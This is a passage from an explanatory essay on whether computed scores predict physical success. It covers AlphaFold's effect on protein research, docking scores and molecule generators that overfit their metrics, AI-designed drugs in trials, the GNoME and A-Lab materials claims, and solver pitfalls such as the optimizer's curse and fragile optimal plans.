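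Hill and Stein found that among proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, the share of X-ray structures solved by molecular replacement rose from just under 50% to about 70%. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the starting models researchers named when they used this method on proteins without a close relative. A good prediction thus makes its own experimental check easier, though researchers still have to grow the crystal.

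### More research, but on which proteins?

In 2021 only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the archive, and many of those entries covered just a fragment, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now has more than 260 million predictions from many species. These are worth far less than the $26 trillion that the same number of experiments would cost at $100,000 each, because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments. Hill and Stein looked at about 547,000 proteins from a database that favours biologically important ones. Only 14% were linked to any paper between 2017 and 2024, not counting papers about their structure.

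To estimate the effect on research, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that didn't. AlphaFold added little information about the first group and a lot about the second. If the annual number of papers grew by 10% for solved proteins and 32% for unsolved ones, research on unsolved proteins would have grown by 20% relative to the rest (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20). Hill and Stein estimated this relative growth at 16 to 25% for the whole period after the release and 35 to 40% for 2024.

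Before 2021, research on solved and unsolved proteins had followed similar trends, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. Both facts make it more plausible that AlphaFold caused the shift. The method can't show how much of the increase was extra research rather than research that would otherwise have gone to solved proteins.

One of the papers was about how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that the egg protein Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea.

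Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold also broadened experimental work on structures. Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted entirely with high confidence, they estimate that deposits of experimental structures rose by 41% and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with new folds became less common. Mohnen and Gans worry about the long-term effect because today's experiments supply the training data for future AI systems.

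Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from 245,396 structures in the same archive. They found that the share of work on novel proteins, which had been falling for years, stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release, mainly in studies that cite it. Something else that happened around 2021 could have contributed to the change in the overall trend. Mohnen and Gans largely avoid this problem by comparing proteins within the same years, but proteins with good predictions may differ from others in ways their analysis couldn't adjust for. The evidence that AlphaFold drew biologists to neglected proteins is therefore stronger for research in general than for structure experiments.

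Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate. They count citations as a sign of use and acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. Productive researchers may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, which would help explain why Hill and Stein saw so little change in the total. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges Google DeepMind's support.

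None of this has yet led to a measurable increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether molecules bind to a protein and found no relative increase for previously unsolved proteins up to 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and companies never publish many of their tests. Many possible targets remain, since a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those.

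A drug company needs to know a protein's role in a disease as well as its shape. When researchers solved the structure of HIV's protease enzyme in 1989, they already knew that the virus couldn't reproduce without it, so chemists could start designing molecules to block it. The first such drug, saquinavir, reached patients in 1995. For many of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold was the first to predict, nobody has yet done the experiments that would link them to a disease.

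## Do computed scores for drugs and materials predict physical success?

Linking a protein to a disease is only the first stage of a drug project. Programs can check answers far better at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What people want to know | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Will acting on this protein help patients? | Whether existing data link the protein to the disease |
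| Designing a molecule | Will it bind to the protein, reach it in the body and do little harm? | Computed scores for binding, solubility and likely side effects |
| Animal tests | Does it work, and is it safe, in a living body? | Measurements from the animals |
| Phase 1 trial (20 to 100 people) | What dose is safe? | Measurements from volunteers |
| Phase 2 trial (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | Measurements from patients |
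| Phase 3 trial (300 to 3,000 patients) | Does it work better than the alternative? | Measurements from many more patients |

Designing a molecule is the easiest stage of drug discovery to turn into a formal question that needs no new measurements. Choosing a target is much harder to formalize this way. A program can rank proteins by how strongly the data link them to a disease, but a protein may be more active in sick people because it is helping them fight the disease. Blocking it would then make them worse.

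Clinical trials are also formally specified. Before a trial starts, its organizers write down what they will measure, in how many patients, and which statistical test will decide the result. A program can run the test, but only after someone has paid to collect the data. Santoro (2026), an essay on investment in AI drug discovery, puts the average cost at about $4 million for a phase 1 trial, $13 million for phase 2 and at least $20 million for phase 3. Companies therefore want computed scores that predict which molecules will succeed.

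### What a docking score measures

Docking programs score every position they try for a molecule. A typical formula rewards hydrogen bonds and close contacts, and penalizes overlapping atoms and rotatable bonds. The total estimates the binding energy, and a more negative number means stronger predicted binding. "Which of these million molecules has the lowest docking score?" is a closed formal question, because the formula determines the answer.

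The score is only a proxy for how tightly the molecule binds in a test tube. At room temperature, binding becomes ten times stronger for every additional 1.4 kilocalories per mole of binding energy. These programs are commonly off by 2 kilocalories per mole, which changes the predicted strength by a factor of nearly 30.

A solver can also exploit patterns in some of the errors, such as a bias toward large molecules. If each well-placed atom adds −0.3 to the score, a molecule with 20 such atoms scores −6 and one with 40 scores −12, which would mean that the larger one binds about 25,000 times as strongly. Real molecules don't improve this much just by growing, and large ones are often hard to dissolve or absorb. Chemists can divide the score by the number of atoms, but then the two molecules tie at −0.3, and a tiny fragment with three perfectly placed atoms may beat both.

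Other scores come from simple rules or from machine learning on past experiments. Lipinski's "rule of five", for example, predicts whether the body will absorb a drug taken as a pill, using limits on the molecule's weight, its greasiness and the number of hydrogen bonds it can form. A program can apply the rule in a fraction of a second, but it excludes some successful drugs and admits a great many useless molecules.

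### How generators get high scores

Molecule generators are programs that propose new molecules instead of choosing from a list. Renz and colleagues showed in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019) that these programs can easily pass the usual tests without being useful.

One group of tests checks that a generator's molecules are chemically valid, differ from one another, do not appear in the training data and resemble that data statistically. Renz and colleagues wrote a trivial program called AddCarbon, which copies a known molecule and inserts one carbon atom, so it would turn ethanol into propanol. Heidenreich notes in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* that AddCarbon gets near-perfect scores on widely used tests of this kind.

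Renz and colleagues also looked at generators that search for molecules with a desired effect, such as blocking a particular protein. They split the experimental data into two halves and trained three models to predict whether a molecule is active:

- The optimization model learned from the first half, and the generator tried to raise its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from different random settings.
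- The data control learned from the other half.

The optimization score rose well above the two control scores, which the generator did not use. All three should have risen together if the generator were finding molecules that are really active. The generator had partly learned features that raised one particular model's score, including quirks that came from that model's random settings.

A reply, *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021), attributes the failures to the predictive models instead of the generators. If the three models already disagree about ordinary molecules, a gap between their scores doesn't prove that the generator exploited anything, and better models should narrow it. The correction is fair, but a company that uses a weak model still gets bad molecules. Agreement between three models is also weaker evidence than a laboratory result,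 because all of them may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

Some faults are easier to remove. *PoseBusters* (2023) tested AI docking programs by adding basic physical checks to the usual requirement of an error below 2 ångströms. These include checks that bond lengths are plausible, that rings that should be flat are flat, and that the molecule doesn't overlap with the protein.

On an older set of test cases, the AI program DiffDock placed 72% of the molecules within 2 ångströms, but only 47% of its predictions also passed the physical tests. On a newer set, the figures were 38% and 12%. Conventional docking programs lost only a few percentage points when the physical tests were added, since their formulas already penalize most of these faults. Anyone who notices overlapping atoms can add a rule against them, just as they could add a missing clause to a sorting specification,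 but no similar rule can require that a molecule cure a disease.

### A better score or more candidates?

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) examines why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools became much faster. Chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year as they could in the early 1980s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

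Their explanation relies on "predictive validity", which they define as how well a test's ranking of candidates would match the ranking on a later, more definitive measure, given enough data. They express it as a correlation coefficient ρ, where 1 means the score predicts merit perfectly and 0 means it doesn't predict merit at all.

A simple calculation shows why ρ matters so much. (Scannell and Bosley use pass marks, but choosing the single best candidate is easier to follow.) Measure both the score and the true merit in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution. A candidate with score s then has an expected merit of ρ × s. The highest of 1,000 scores is 3.24 on average, so with ρ = 0.5 the best-scoring candidate has an expected merit of

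0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62.

| Candidates | Expected highest score | Expected merit, ρ = 0.5 | Expected merit, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 1.95 |

With ρ = 0.4, the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an expected merit of 1.54. A company would have to score more than 20,000 candidates to match what a test with ρ = 0.5 achieves with 1,000. The top score also doesn't reliably identify an exceptional candidate. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the top scorer has about a 5% chance of truly belonging in the top thousandth, compared with 0.1% for a random pick.

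These figures depend on the relation between score and merit staying the same at extreme scores. A generator that invents molecules to raise the score may do worse than they suggest, for reasons related to the optimizer's curse.

Scannell and Bosley found that across much of the range they studied, raising ρ, the correlation between test scores and real outcomes, by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates. When ρwas very low, even testing a thousand times as many hardly helped. Combining several weaker tests is also a poor substitute for one more accurate test. In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good enough, and each test passes the tenth that score highest. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33, and three with 0.6 need 70.

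An extra test can make the selection worse if it agrees closely with an earlier test but poorly with the final outcome. Anyone who checks one computed score against another runs this risk.

They suggest that researchers find good drugs where an animal or laboratory model predicts human results well, and companies then move on to diseases whose models are worse. This would explain the puzzle, but it remains a hypothesis, because people rarely know a model's true correlation with results in patients. Evidence does suggest that many animal tests predict human results poorly. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomized trials in people.

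### What faster design saves

AI has made it faster to design molecules. *AI Meets IPF*, an article by the AI drug developer Insilico Medicine, reports an average of 13 months from the start of a project to a molecule ready for the final safety tests before human trials. The company gives the industry average as two and a half to four years.

Amdahl's law, which limited how much an instant theorem prover could speed up a field, also limits how much faster design can speed up drug development. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials. If design takes another 4 years, the total is 14.8 years, leaving out animal tests and regulatory review. Cutting design to 13 months reduces the total to 11.9 years, making the process about 1.25 times as fast. Even if design took no time, the process would be only 1.37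 times as fast.

Those years matter to patients and investors, but AI could save more by reducing the number of failures. How much it saves depends on where the failures happen. Suppose that 50% of drugs succeed in phase 1, 40% of those succeed in phase 2, and 60% of those succeed in phase 3, and that regulators approve every drug that passes all three. Each approval then requires an average of 8.3 phase 1 trials, 4.2 phase 2 trials and 1.7 phase 3 trials. At Santoro's prices, with $20 million for each phase 3 trial, these trials cost $121 million per approval.

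| Assumption | Drugs that reach approval | Trial costs per approval |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 50%, 40% and 60% | 12% | $121 million |
| Phase 1 success rises to 85% | 20% | $107 million |
| Phase 2 success rises to 68% | 20% | $85 million |

The improvements in phase 1 and phase 2 each raise the share of drugs that reach approval by a factor of 1.7. But the phase 2 improvement saves $36 million per approval, while the phase 1 improvement saves only $14 million, because a company with better phase 1 results still has to run just as many phase 2 and phase 3 trials for each approved drug. The real costs are far higher. The usual estimate of $2.6 billion per drug includes research before the trials and the cost of tying up money for years, and many phase 3 trials cost much more than $20 million.

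### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

So far, AI seems to have improved results mainly in phase 1. The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (about 87%) succeeded in phase 1, compared with an industry average that various sources put between 40% and 65%. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded.

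Santoro treats a 40% success rate as ordinary for the industry, while the research firm PitchBook, quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, counts it as an improvement on an average of 29%. Ten trials are too few to decide between these views, because if 4 of 10 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

More recent figures show a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase 1, which Roland describes as a substantial advantage. Their phase 2 results were similar to those of the other drugs, and too few had reached phase 3 to analyse. The group was again small, and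 industry-wide success rates had not changed.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for this pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how long it stays in the body. Computed scores deal with properties like these, and there is plenty of past data to learn from. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the idea about the disease is wrong.

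AI-derived drugs may do better in phase 1 partly because of which projects were chosen. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland compares companies of similar size, which doesn't remove this difference. A fair test would compare AI-designed and conventional drugs for the same targets.

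Several failures fit the explanation that the molecules were sound but the biological theory behind them was wrong. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293, which was safe in a trial with 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS was supposed to lower a marker of nerve damage in the blood, but the marker rose. In early results for Recursion's REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after the benefit failed to hold up. The explanation does not fit every failure, since Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug after the treatment killed two patients in phase 1.

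### A trial of rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a better test of AI's abilities than most, because AI helped choose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within a few years. Insilico's software ranked a protein called TNIK as the most promising target, and other software designed a molecule to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a molecule ready for the final safety tests took about 18 months.

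In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6).

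The difference is about 119 millilitres. Combining the two intervals gives a margin of roughly 130 millilitres either way, so chance could still explain the result. The measurement is also noisy. In two patients, two readings taken before treatment differed by more than 600 millilitres, five times the apparent effect. Breathing capacity is a proxy, though a good one, for how long and how well patients live, which is what they care about most.

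A larger trial will give much stronger evidence on whether the drug works. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in phase 3. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that about 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take the drug or a placebo for a year, with the main results expected in October 2029. The trial will therefore take about three years, compared with the year and a half an AI system took to choose the target and design the molecule.

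As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide in early 2027.

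Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation and machine learning, but the company's head of research has said he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". The drug's target was already known, and an approved drug, deucravacitinib, blocks the same protein. Zasocitinib's success shows that computed scores can help find an excellent molecule for a target already known to matter, but it is weaker evidence that computers can choose targets.

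### A score for crystals

Materials scientists have a score with a firmer basis in physics. Programs use density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, to calculate a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. A crystal is unlikely to last if its atoms could lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds.

Suppose two elements, A and B, form a known compound AB with an energy of −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom, measured relative to the pure elements. A program proposes a new compound, A₃B, with an energy of −0.25 eV per atom. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Their average energy would be

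(2 × −0.60 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.30 eV per atom.

A₃B tends to break down because its energy is 0.05 eV per atom higher than that of the most stable combination of materials with the same overall composition. On a graph of energy against composition, the most stable combinations form a line called the convex hull, so A₃B has an "energy above the hull" of 0.05 eV per atom. If its energy were −0.35 eV per atom, A₃B would lie below this line and become part of a new hull.

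A program can calculate this score for any proposed crystal, but the score does not determine whether people can make the crystal. Diamond lies above the hull at ordinary pressure because graphite is more stable, yet diamonds last for billions of years. In 2016 Wenhao Sun, Gerbrand Ceder and others examined almost 30,000 known crystals and found that about half were above the hull, typically by 0.015 eV per atom. Conversely, a crystal on the hull may be impossible to make if every recipe produces something else first.

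### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to search for stable crystals. GNoME predicted the energies of candidates, and the team checked the most promising ones with density functional theory and added the results to GNoME's training data. They found 2.2 million structures calculated to be stable relative to previously known materials. About 381,000 remained stable when the team also compared the new structures with one another. Scientists had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

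When GNoME received a candidate's full structure, another calculation confirmed more than 80% of the crystals it predicted to be stable. This figure therefore measures how well one program predicts another's results. As physical evidence, the team pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 381,000 structures. That is about 0.2%, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

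The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, with one element swapped for a similar one. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out almost any practical use. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", a word they reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use.

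Cheetham and Seshadri found the compositions broadly credible and the approach sound. They object mainly to the question, because DeepMind asked for stable crystals and the score does not reward usefulness. A programmer could exclude promethium, which is radioactive, with one line of code. But battery materials must conduct ions, survive thousands of charges and cost little, and the convex hull contains no information about these properties.

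### A robot laboratory checks its own work

On the same day as the GNoME paper, Ceder's group at Berkeley published results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making predicted compounds. The A-Lab used AI trained on the scientific literature to choose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and measured the products with X-rays. Software then determined from the X-ray patterns whether the intended compound made up most of the sample. The group reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

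Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and others reanalysed the data on 43 A-Lab products, two more than in the headline figure, and concluded in 2024 that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that about two thirds of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted.

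This second problem arises because programs usually give each element its own positions in a crystal. In a real crystal, two similar metals may share the same positions at random, and heat favours this disorder. If two metals mix in equal amounts at 1,000 kelvin, the mixing lowers the free energy, which determines stability, by about 0.06 eV per shared position. If a quarter of the atoms are in such positions, the reduction is 0.015 eV per atom, which can be enough to make the disordered version more stable than the ordered one. The standard hull calculation leaves this effect out because it describes crystals at absolute zero.

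The ordered and disordered versions often produce X-ray patterns that differ only in some weak peaks. Software that looks for the predicted crystal can therefore report a match when the robot has made a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades.

Ceder had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better than the software did, but said the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The criticism doesn't change the fact that the robots chose recipes and made compounds without human help. But the claim of 41 new compounds depended on the software's analysis, so the laboratory's aim doesn't justify the count. People can rely on a small, well-tested checker to verify a formal proof, whereas the A-Lab's checker had to interpret noisy measurements and was one of the least reliable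 parts of the system.

A similar problem came up in 2025, when Microsoft researchers asked their AI system MatterGen for a crystal with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. It proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. A laboratory made the compound and measured 169, about 15% below the target, so the computed score had predicted this property fairly well. The researchers noted that the two metals were disordered in the real sample. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the disordered compound had been in the literature since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

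Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME project, has since co-founded Periodic Labs. In September 2025, the company announced $300 million in funding to build laboratories where AI systems can test their own proposals by experiment.

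## What does a strong solver do to an imperfect model?

Chemists can test a high-scoring molecule before any patient takes it, but a company planning tomorrow's deliveries usually learns how good its plan was by carrying it out. Such planning is part of operations research, the use of mathematical models to make practical decisions. *Changing the Future of Operations Research* traces the field's recognition to the period from 1940 to 1945, when its practitioners worked on military operations. Practitioners now help schedule delivery vans, power plants and school classes. They write each decision as a formal question and give it to a solver, a program that searches for the best answer.

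### A bakery's day as a model

Suppose a bakery has to decide how many batches of bread (x) and cake (y) to make tomorrow. These two numbers are the variables. The staff can prepare 10 batches a day and the oven runs for 16 hours. Bread takes one hour of oven time per batch and cake takes two. The constraints are therefore

x + y ≤ 10

x + 2y ≤ 16

and neither number can be negative. A batch of bread earns $40 and a batch of cake $60, so the objective is to make 40x + 60y as large as possible.

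The best plan is 4 batches of bread and 6 of cake, which earns $520. To check that no plan does better, multiply both constraints by 20 and add them:

40x + 60y ≤ 200 + 320 = 520

Thanks to this short proof, the baker doesn't have to trust the solver. But the proof covers only what the modeller wrote down.

| Part of the model | What it includes | What the modeller left out |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Batches of bread and cake | Hiring a helper or changing the prices |
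| Constraints | Preparation and oven time | Bread has to be ready by 7 a.m. |
| Data | Two hours and $60 per batch of cake | Baking times vary, and some cakes may not sell |
| Objective | Tomorrow's profit | A regular customer who finds no bread may not come back |

### Delivery routes that drivers couldn't use

UPS left out much more in its first attempt to optimize drivers' routes. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the development of ORION, a system that tells each of the company's 55,000 American drivers in which order to make that day's 140 to 160 stops. The first version looked for the cheapest order that met every promised delivery time. Team members tried its routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The team then had 12 months to prove the idea or end the project.

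The routes differed too much from day to day. Drivers had learned patterns that kept them away from schools when children were leaving, for example. Loaders had packed the vans for the old patterns, so drivers following the new routes spent longer looking for packages. Shops and offices expected their deliveries early, but the program sometimes scheduled them for the end of the day, when the driver would be coming to collect packages anyway. The map also had the wrong locations for some customers.

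UPS had been delivering packages for about a century, but it had few written rules for what made a good route. The team spent months building routes by hand for a single driver before it found the missing idea. Planners already had a "base route" for each area, which gave the order in which to visit the streets if every street had a delivery. The new version used it to give each customer a preferred range of positions in the day's order. The program then looked for the lowest total of

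travel cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for positions outside the preferred range.

It also penalized left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, because both can cause accidents. In 2007, a UPS vice-president stopped a demonstration ride midway to ask whether the company had been rewarding drivers for doing the wrong thing all these years.

### How companies measured the savings

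ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy. By December 2015 it had saved $320 million, and UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once all drivers used it. The company also expected to drive 100 million fewer miles a year, or about seven per driver per working day. *The four C's of winning with IoT* (2018), from INFORMS, an American association for operations research, later put the savings at $350 million to $400 million a year.

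Holland and colleagues all worked for UPS, but a finance group with no stake in the project checked their figures. The company monitored every delivery centre before, during and after the change, and a centre had to show better results for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the solver's effect from the effects of other changes. The team also corrected maps, updated old time measurements and trained drivers, and some of that would have saved money without a solver.

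Preparing the description of the world took six days per route on average. At that rate, 55,000 routes would take about 1,300 person-years. Despite this work, some drivers can do better than ORION.

INFORMS's *MISO* describes a different kind of scheduling problem, deciding when each power plant in an electricity market should be on or off. The Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator, which covered 13 American states, makes these decisions using mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for "on" and 0 for "off".

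Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. Plant A can supply up to 80 at $20 per megawatt-hour. Plant B costs $30 but can't run below 50 megawatts, and plant C costs $50 and can run at any level up to 40. Running the cheapest plant at full power means taking 80 megawatts from A and 20 from C, which costs $2,600 an hour. Taking 50 megawatts each from A and B costs $2,500.

According to INFORMS, the region saved $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010. The figure comes from the operator's own annual study. It is weaker evidence than UPS's mileage because it depends on what electricity would have cost without the market, which nobody can observe. It also includes savings from the whole market, and the solver is only one part of that market.

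### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a company compares two projects that are both worth zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one estimate is +1, so the company picks a project that looks worth 1. In the fourth, both estimates are −1, so the chosen project looks worth −1. The chosen project's estimate therefore averages (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although the project is worth zero.

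*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its main example, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate has a 1/2 chance of being below zero, so the chance that all three are is 1/8. The option with the highest estimate therefore looks better than it is seven times out of eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

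Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. Let V stand for an estimate and μ for a true value, let c be the chosen option and b the option that is truly best. Then V(c) is at least V(b), because c had the highest estimate, and μ(c) is at most μ(b), because b is truly best. It follows that

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The right side averages zero because the estimate for any fixed option is correct on average. The left side is the disappointment, so its average can't be negative.

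The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time. (Smith and Winkler first printed the disappointment as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007.) The effect also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If both of the company's projects depend on the same guess about the oil price, the two estimates are too high or too low together, and the winning estimate averages zero again.

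A choice can disappoint without being a mistake, since the choice makes no difference when all the options are worth the same. The harm comes when some estimates are less accurate than others. Suppose one option is known to be worth exactly 1, while ten speculative options are worth zero and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 82% of the time, at least one speculative estimate will exceed 1, and a decision maker who picks the highest estimate will reject the only option with any value.

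Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates with some scepticism, by moving each one towards what past experience suggests. If the true values of similar options vary with standard deviation τ around an average m, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the best guess for an option is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With m = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, this halves every speculative estimate. At least one of the ten original estimates must now be above 2 to beat the safe option, which happens about 21% of the time.

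Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get these probabilities. A government about to build its first tidal power station has no records from which to estimate them, but a company that makes thousands of similar decisions does. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies online experiments that use the same data to select a change and to measure its effect, which makes the selected changes look better than they are. In tests at Meta, Mudd and colleagues found that their version of the correction removed more of this bias than existing methods did.

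### Plans that fail when the data are slightly wrong

A solver tends to use all the slack the constraints allow. The bakery's plan fills all 16 hours of oven time. If a batch of cake takes 2.2 hours instead of 2, the plan needs 17.2 hours, and the last cakes won't be ready.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for this weakness in 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library that researchers use to test solvers. One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. At the plan a commercial solver calls optimal, one constraint comes down to

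104,958.3 − 104,934.9 ≥ 23.4,

which just holds. The second number is a sum of terms with coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably describe real equipment and can't be accurate to seven digits. If these coefficients are all 0.1% too low, the second number rises by 104.9 and the left side falls to about −81.5. The plan then misses the requirement by about 450% of the required amount.

Errors are unlikely to all point in the worst direction, so *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) also reports results for 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%. The plan broke the constraint about half the time, and in 18% of cases it missed by more than 150%. Across the collection, errors of only 0.01% were enough to break some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 problems. Nobody knew how accurate the original data were, so the researchers judged from the digits which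 numbers were uncertain.

Their remedy is robust optimization. The modeller specifies a set of possible data, such as a range for each uncertain number, and the solver looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraints for everything in that set. Dalrymple and colleagues' safety proposal uses the same idea by requiring a proof to cover every event that a cautious world model allows.

For the bakery, suppose a batch of cake may take from 2 to 2.2 hours. The oven constraint becomes x + 2.2y ≤ 16, and the best plan is 5 batches of each, for a profit of $500. Protecting against slow cakes lowers profit by $20, or about 4%. In the NETLIB problems, protecting against errors of 0.1% always worsened the objective by less than 1%.

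A solver's optimal design can fail when the real settings differ slightly from those in the model. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, designed an antenna made of 40 rings that should receive signals from a narrow range of directions and ignore most others. On a scale where the wanted signals score between 0.9 and 1, the ordinary optimal design limited unwanted ones to 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the settings of the rings, the unwanted level in 100 simulated antennas was between 97 and 536, so the design was useless. A robust design let through 0.065 without errors, more than three times as much as the ordinary one, but stayed below 0.066 with the same errors.

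Engineers can also limit the probability that a plan fails, instead of ruling out failure for every value in a set of possible data. This is often less cautious, but it requires knowing how likely the various errors are. Ben-Tal and colleagues say that such a limit suits a call centre with thousands of customers a day better than a pension fund, since each saver retires only once.

Robust optimization's guarantees cover only data within the chosen set. They protect against wrong numbers but not missing constraints. UPS's first program didn't account for how the loaders had packed the van, and perfectly accurate maps and travel times wouldn't have fixed that.

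### AI solvers and the programs that score them

AI has extended this kind of search from numbers to whole programs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones.

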